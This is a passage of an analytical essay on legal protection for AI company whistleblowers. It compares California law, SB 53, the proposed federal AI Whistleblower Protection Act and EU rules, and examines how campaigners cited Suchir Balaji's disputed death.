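If Balaji had sent his essay to the US Justice Department while he still worked at OpenAI, section 1102.5 would have protected him, and so would the federal bill. He could also have named the datasets. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against someone who reveals trade secrets, which are valuable because the company keeps them secret. But since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has shielded people from lawsuits and prosecution if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Such a report might have achieved very little, though, given that the US government has since backed OpenAI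 in the Times case.

California also required developers to publish documentation about their training data by January 2026, according to the legislature's summary of existing law in SB 53. An employee, such as someone in Balaji's former job, who reasonably believed that a company's documentation violated this requirement could report it to the state under Section 1102.5.

The position is different for a danger that breaks no law. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that a user could, with a little effort, get the model's help in making a biological weapon. In 2024, Section 1102.5 would not have protected an employee who told the government. SB 53 now could, if it covers the employee and the danger is large enough. If the model instead helped people build ordinary explosives, SB 53's extra protection would not apply, however many people might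 die, because its list does not include conventional weapons. The federal bill would cover both cases, provided the company had failed to respond appropriately.

None of these laws mentions outside safety groups such as METR, although the dispute over OpenAI's 2026 firings was partly about contact with outsiders. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect reports outside the chain of command only if they go to colleagues or the authorities. The federal bill is slightly looser because it protects reports to an individual "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate. A lawyer might argue that this includes an evaluator hired by the company to investigate an incident, but the argument seems unlikely to work for a group with no such arrangement.

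### Should the law protect disclosures to the press?

The European Union already protects some whistleblowers who go public. Under its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, they keep their protection if they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can also go public directly if they reasonably believe the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with the problem. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive covers only breaches of EU law, so a claim about US copyright would not qualify. If California had the same rule on going public, Balaji's best argument would have been that no agency was likely to act on a copyright complaint.

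Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose adding a similar provision to the federal bill. Their amendment would protect public disclosure if earlier reports had brought no adequate action, if the worker reasonably believed there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health, or if reporting first would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. It would not cover classified information. They object that when official channels fail, workers must currently either stay quiet or lose all protection. They also argue that a right to alert the public could be a lighter alternative to detailed regulation, since companies could innovate freely until somebody saw a problem.

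Ganz and Koch helped to write that proposal, but in a guide they published the same month, they advised lawmakers against protecting public disclosure, saying it is "unprecedented in the US". That is too strong, because federal employees already have such protection. As Silverman noted in the Boeing case, the Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" of wrongdoing that a federal employee makes, unless a law or a secrecy order forbids it, and courts have applied this to disclosures to the press. Extending the same right to employees of private AI companies would be new.

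The better objection is that disclosures can expose secrets. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's trade secrets by hiring one of its employees. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability might also help terrorists or foreign governments reproduce it. Such details can stay confidential if the employee reports to a regulator rather than a newspaper. If an employee's accusation is reasonable but wrong, a front-page story may also do the company lasting damage, whereas an agency can drop the matter quietly.

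These are good reasons not to protect everything an employee tells a reporter, but they are much weaker against a disclosure like Balaji's, which contained hardly any inside information. A law could protect public statements that reveal no trade secrets and still require people to take sensitive material to the authorities. The Right to Warn signatories asked companies for roughly that. Such a law would not prevent mistaken accusations, but defamation law already deals with some of those, and the requirement of reasonable belief would deny protection to the wildest ones.

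### The bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where it remains, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460, which is also pending, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill.

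The annual defence bill may offer a quicker route, because Congress treats it as must-pass legislation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) reported in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed nearly the same protections as amendment 6115 to the bill in June 2026. Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June marks other amendments to the bill as "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means members may take them up later. Cooper and Burke (2026) explained in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. It is not clear whether the final bill will include amendment 6115.

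A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a much broader bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues praised these only "to an extent" and considered Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals.

Even the bill's supporters want to change it. Gitau and colleagues' main complaint about its wording is that a worker who reports a danger must also show that the company failed to "appropriately respond". Nobody has defined that phrase, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. Gitau and colleagues would delete this requirement, leaving the same "substantial and specific danger" standard that federal employees have had for decades. They would also extend the bill to violations of state AI laws and to staff at outside groups that test models under a written agreement with the developer. Luskin would add cases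 where a company breaks its own safety rules, such as OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024.

Other proposals deal with the pressures that keep AI workers quiet. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity explicitly in its remedies, because courts have not settled whether a worker can recover unvested shares. By their figures, equity makes up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic. They would protect workers whose visas depend on their employer, and fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. They also propose a rule, like one the SEC already enforces, that would forbid companies to use confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage protected reports. The present bill would make such an agreement unenforceable against someone who reports, but a worker who doesn't know that may never risk reporting. The SEC-style rule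 would make a company liable for using such an agreement at all, as OpenAI did in its exit papers until 2024.

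## How his death was used in calls to protect AI workers

Several supporters of laws to protect AI workers have cited Balaji's death as a reason to pass them. But his parents have mostly asked for a new investigation into how he died.

San Francisco police found Balaji dead in his apartment on 26 November 2024. The city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, and police said they had no evidence of foul play. His parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, dispute the ruling. On 14 February 2025 the police and the medical examiner confirmed the ruling in a final report and closed the case (Schwartz and Garfinkle, *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide*, 2025). The parents had sued two weeks earlier for the release of the city's records, as the public broadcaster KQED reported. They later dropped the suit, according to Jacob Silverman's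 investigation for The Nation, *The Death of an AI Whistleblower* (2026). By May 2026 their immediate goal was to have the ruling changed to "undetermined", according to a local television station's report (Wang, *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling*, 2026).

### Calls for an investigation

Balaji's parents have mainly demanded that the FBI investigate his death. About 100 people came to a vigil that the family organised in late December 2024. Ramarao told them that her son had been "a witness in a very critical case" and that nobody had taken this into account, according to Rodgers's Mercury News story, *Congressman Ro Khanna calls for 'full and transparent' investigation*. Calling him a witness goes slightly beyond the record, because the Times's lawyers had asked for his files but had not called him to testify.

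Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, took up the parents' request in January 2025, writing on X that, given Ramarao's concerns, the FBI or another suitable agency should conduct a "full and transparent investigation". He told reporters that the family had unanswered questions, but did not say what he thought the answers would be. Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, said she was relieved that police had reopened the case, although the police told Garfinkle and Schwartz that it had never been closed. OpenAI said it had offered to help the police if needed.

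After the final report, Khanna and Fielder seem to have dropped the matter, and neither office answered Silverman's questions about it. He takes this as a loss of interest, but it could also mean that they had asked for an investigation and were satisfied when the police finished one.

These were calls for answers about Balaji's death, not for new whistleblower law. Whether the family deserved those answers, as Khanna said, is a separate question from whether AI workers need an employment statute to protect them.

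### Calls for new law

On 2 January 2025, Whistleblower Network News, a site that promotes a petition for the federal bill, published Schweller's *Death of OpenAI Whistleblower Increases Scrutiny of AI Whistleblower Protections* (2025), which said the death had "further increased scrutiny around the lack of strong whistleblower protections". But all the scrutiny Schweller described came before Balaji died: a Senate hearing in September 2024, the complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and a letter from five senators. He also dated the discovery of the body to December instead of November, and repeated the mistake in *San Fransisco Police Rule OpenAI Whistleblower Death a Suicide in Final Report* (2025).

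In *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, published in Tech Policy Press in August 2025, three research assistants at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a think tank, wrote that the "tragic case" of Balaji underscored the importance of legal protection (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025). They gave the official ruling on his death, then said the circumstances had "raised concerns about the intense pressure" on people who try to hold powerful companies to account. They didn't say who had pressured Balaji, or how. They also described him as "reportedly preparing to testify", which overstates his remark that he would try to testify.

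Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labour law blog OnLabor, gave the case one sentence. Right after mentioning the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose, he writes that Balaji "died by suicide only months after he accused OpenAI". The gap was in fact about five weeks. Gantt doesn't claim that the accusation led to the death, but readers of an article about protecting people from retaliation will probably connect the two. His best example of why the federal bill is needed is a hypothetical employee who reveals that a chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes. The bill would protect that person, but SB 53 probably would not.

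*AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a Bloomberg Government op-ed by whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, argues for a federal law without mentioning Balaji's death. It mentions him only as an example of what the public learns from insiders, saying that he "blew the whistle" on OpenAI's use of copyrighted material. This is the most accurate of these accounts, though it says that the bill covers "external reports" without adding that reports to newspapers are excluded.

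Silverman made the largest claim, that the aftermath of Balaji's death revealed "a profound and troubling failure to protect and support AI whistleblowers". He called the evidence about the death "mixed" and did not argue that anyone killed Balaji. He also wrote that Balaji had "announced himself as a whistleblower" in the Times, though Balaji does not seem to have used that word about himself. Silverman described him as under severe pressure in his last month but reported no act of retaliation by OpenAI.

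### Testing the argument

None of these writers sets out the argument in steps. As far as one can reconstruct it, it needs four premises:

1. Balaji was a whistleblower.
2. The law did not protect him.
3. This gap harmed him, or it discourages others from speaking out.
4. The proposed laws would close the gap.

Balaji was a whistleblower in the loose sense that scholars use. That is enough for his case to support the argument for protecting AI workers, because the federal bill would also have covered him.

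California law would have covered Balaji's complaint if he had taken it to a manager or a government agency while he worked at OpenAI, so it is only partly true that the law did not protect him.

The argument fails when it claims that the gap in the law harmed him. To show that better law would have helped Balaji, a campaigner has to name a harm it would have prevented or remedied. Whistleblower statutes deal with punishment by an employer, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI punished him. He wasn't obviously shut out of the industry either. Friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that his first months after leaving were surprisingly normal and that he advised at least one AI startup. His parents told the Mercury News that he was seeking funders for a nonprofit.

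No retaliation against Balaji is known, and his death is not evidence that whistleblower law failed, whichever side is right about how he died. NRI Pulse's *Parents Intensify Fight Over OpenAI Whistleblower Suchir Balaji's Death* (2026) noted that no authority had publicly linked the death to his whistleblowing. The official finding gives the manner of death but no reason for it. If his parents are right that it was a homicide, it was already a crime, and a statute offering reinstatement and back pay would not have stopped it.

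Silverman compares Balaji with John Barnett, a former Boeing employee who died in March 2024, partway through several days of testimony against the company. Barnett left a letter in which he blamed Boeing and condemned the whole system of whistleblower protection. How much weight to give the letter is debatable, but it is his own account. Silverman thinks Barnett's complaint applies equally to Balaji, but he offers nothing from Balaji to support this.

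A campaigner might answer that retaliation is too narrow a test, because speaking out is hard on people even when their employer doesn't retaliate. Daren Firestone, a lawyer who often represents whistleblowers, told Garfinkle and Schwartz that loneliness and doubt are common among them, which is partly why he tells clients to stay anonymous and use official channels. He was speaking generally, and nobody has shown that Balaji felt this way. Even if many insiders do, the bills would do little to help, because they mostly let workers bring claims after a company has retaliated.

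Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer, co-founded Psst.org, which runs what she calls an "information escrow". Workers deposit complaints or memos in a digital lockbox, and the service can connect those from the same company so that nobody has to come forward alone. It also offers media training and introductions to therapists. A lone insider with Balaji's concerns might have found these services more useful than a right to sue.

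The proposed laws would not have closed the gap for Balaji either, because SB 53 and the federal bill both leave out the press.

### Whether others stay quiet

Campaigners can argue for protecting AI workers without making any claim about why Balaji died, so new findings about his death would not undermine their argument. They can say that AI workers do not know what the law protects, that they hear frightening stories about people who spoke out, and that some of them therefore say nothing. Cortese and colleagues make this argument when they write that fear can deter insiders "even without direct retaliation".

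There is decent evidence, independent of Balaji's case, that the law is unclear and contracts are restrictive. The Right to Warn signatories said that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept people from raising concerns. Sophie Luskin, the Princeton researcher who has written in support of the federal bill, told Silverman that AI employees find their rights "particularly unclear and confusing". This evidence comes from people who want the law changed, but the signatories were describing their own situation, and OpenAI's exit papers support their account.

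Evidence about the effect of Balaji's story is much harder to find, and none of the campaigners cites a survey that asked AI workers whether his death had made them less willing to come forward. Gantt cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic expressed worry about how their employers were developing AI, but worried employees may be more likely to speak out. Cortese and colleagues cite a 2007 report in which whistleblowers detected 43% of fraud cases at private corporations, compared with 19% for professional auditors. If those figures are roughly right, they show why silence would be harmful, but they don't measure how common it is.

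Some insiders were clearly still willing to speak out, including the twelve former employees who asked to file a brief against OpenAI in 2025 and the three safety researchers it fired in 2026. These cases are weak evidence too, since they leave out anyone who was frightened into silence. The story has probably deterred somebody, but nobody can say how many people.

If the story frightens people, campaigners add to the problem by repeating it. At the vigil, Ramarao asked what the value of speaking the truth was "if by speaking truth someone could lose their life". An engineer who hears this may conclude that Congress should act, or that it is safer to keep quiet.

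### What the bill's sponsors cited

Balaji's case seems to have had very little effect on the federal bill. When Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, his office published *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which included statements from four lawmakers and the leaders of five supporting groups. None of the statements mentioned Balaji. The background note cited a letter that Grassley had sent to Sam Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's restrictive agreements. Grassley gave a further reason in an interview that his office publicised, saying that AI whistleblowers had come to him and said "things aren't right". The U.S. Senate text of the bill goes straight from its title to its definitions, without the findings that some bills use to explain why they are needed.

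In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the letter cited the Right to Warn signatories, engineers who had exposed models released without proper safeguards, and former staff who had revealed data on harm to young people. It did not name Balaji or Kokotajlo, and none of its examples concerned copyright.

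Whistleblower Network News also left Balaji out of its report on the bill's introduction, Schweller's *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* (2025), which credited the Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint. Schweller had tied Balaji's death to the need for a law four months earlier.

New Jersey's Assembly passed a resolution on AI whistleblowers in January 2025. The voluntary commitments it asks companies to make closely follow the Right to Warn letter, as does the passage Cortese and colleagues quote, which describes employees as "among the few individuals capable of holding the companies accountable". The timing could wrongly suggest that Balaji's death prompted the resolution, because he was constantly in the news that month.

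Balaji's case may have come up in private. The bill's sponsors would have had good reason not to mention it publicly, since his family disputes the circumstances of his death and copyright fits awkwardly with their focus on public safety and national security. Still, the complaint about OpenAI's agreements reached the SEC three months before his interview, and it explains Grassley's interest well enough without Balaji's case.

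### Whether campaigners should use it

Some people think a disputed death is a poor basis for a campaign. Elon Musk, a rival of Altman's, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson took up the parents' doubts, and an anonymous promoter launched a cryptocurrency in Balaji's name. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics quotes the media ethicist Subramaniam Vincent in *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Fuels ‘Conspiracy Theory’ Boosted by Elon Musk*, where he attributes some of the family's suspicion to how little the police had said. By 2026, Silverman thought people were more likely to remember Balaji "as a right-wing meme" than as a catalyst for reform.

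The publicity has caused problems. One friend told Garfinkle and Schwartz that it was hard to move on "with this constantly in the news". A copyright lawyer who thought Balaji had misread the law would criticise his essay only anonymously because of the conspiracy theories around his death, and that is bad for anyone who wants people to take his argument seriously.

Balaji's parents campaign on his death themselves, so it would be odd for a stranger to tell them that doing so harms the family. They told Wang that they had set up a foundation in his name, had contacted whistleblower groups, and planned to meet policymakers in Washington. Ramarao asked for protection for corporate whistleblowers and court witnesses.

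But Balaji's parents don't support everything that other people do with the case. They say that he was killed and want witnesses kept safe, while Gantt says that he died by suicide and wants a law against retaliation at work. A campaigner who accepts the official finding of suicide and uses the death to argue for that law relies on an account that the parents reject. Ronickher and Rothberg avoided this problem by citing only what Balaji said about OpenAI.
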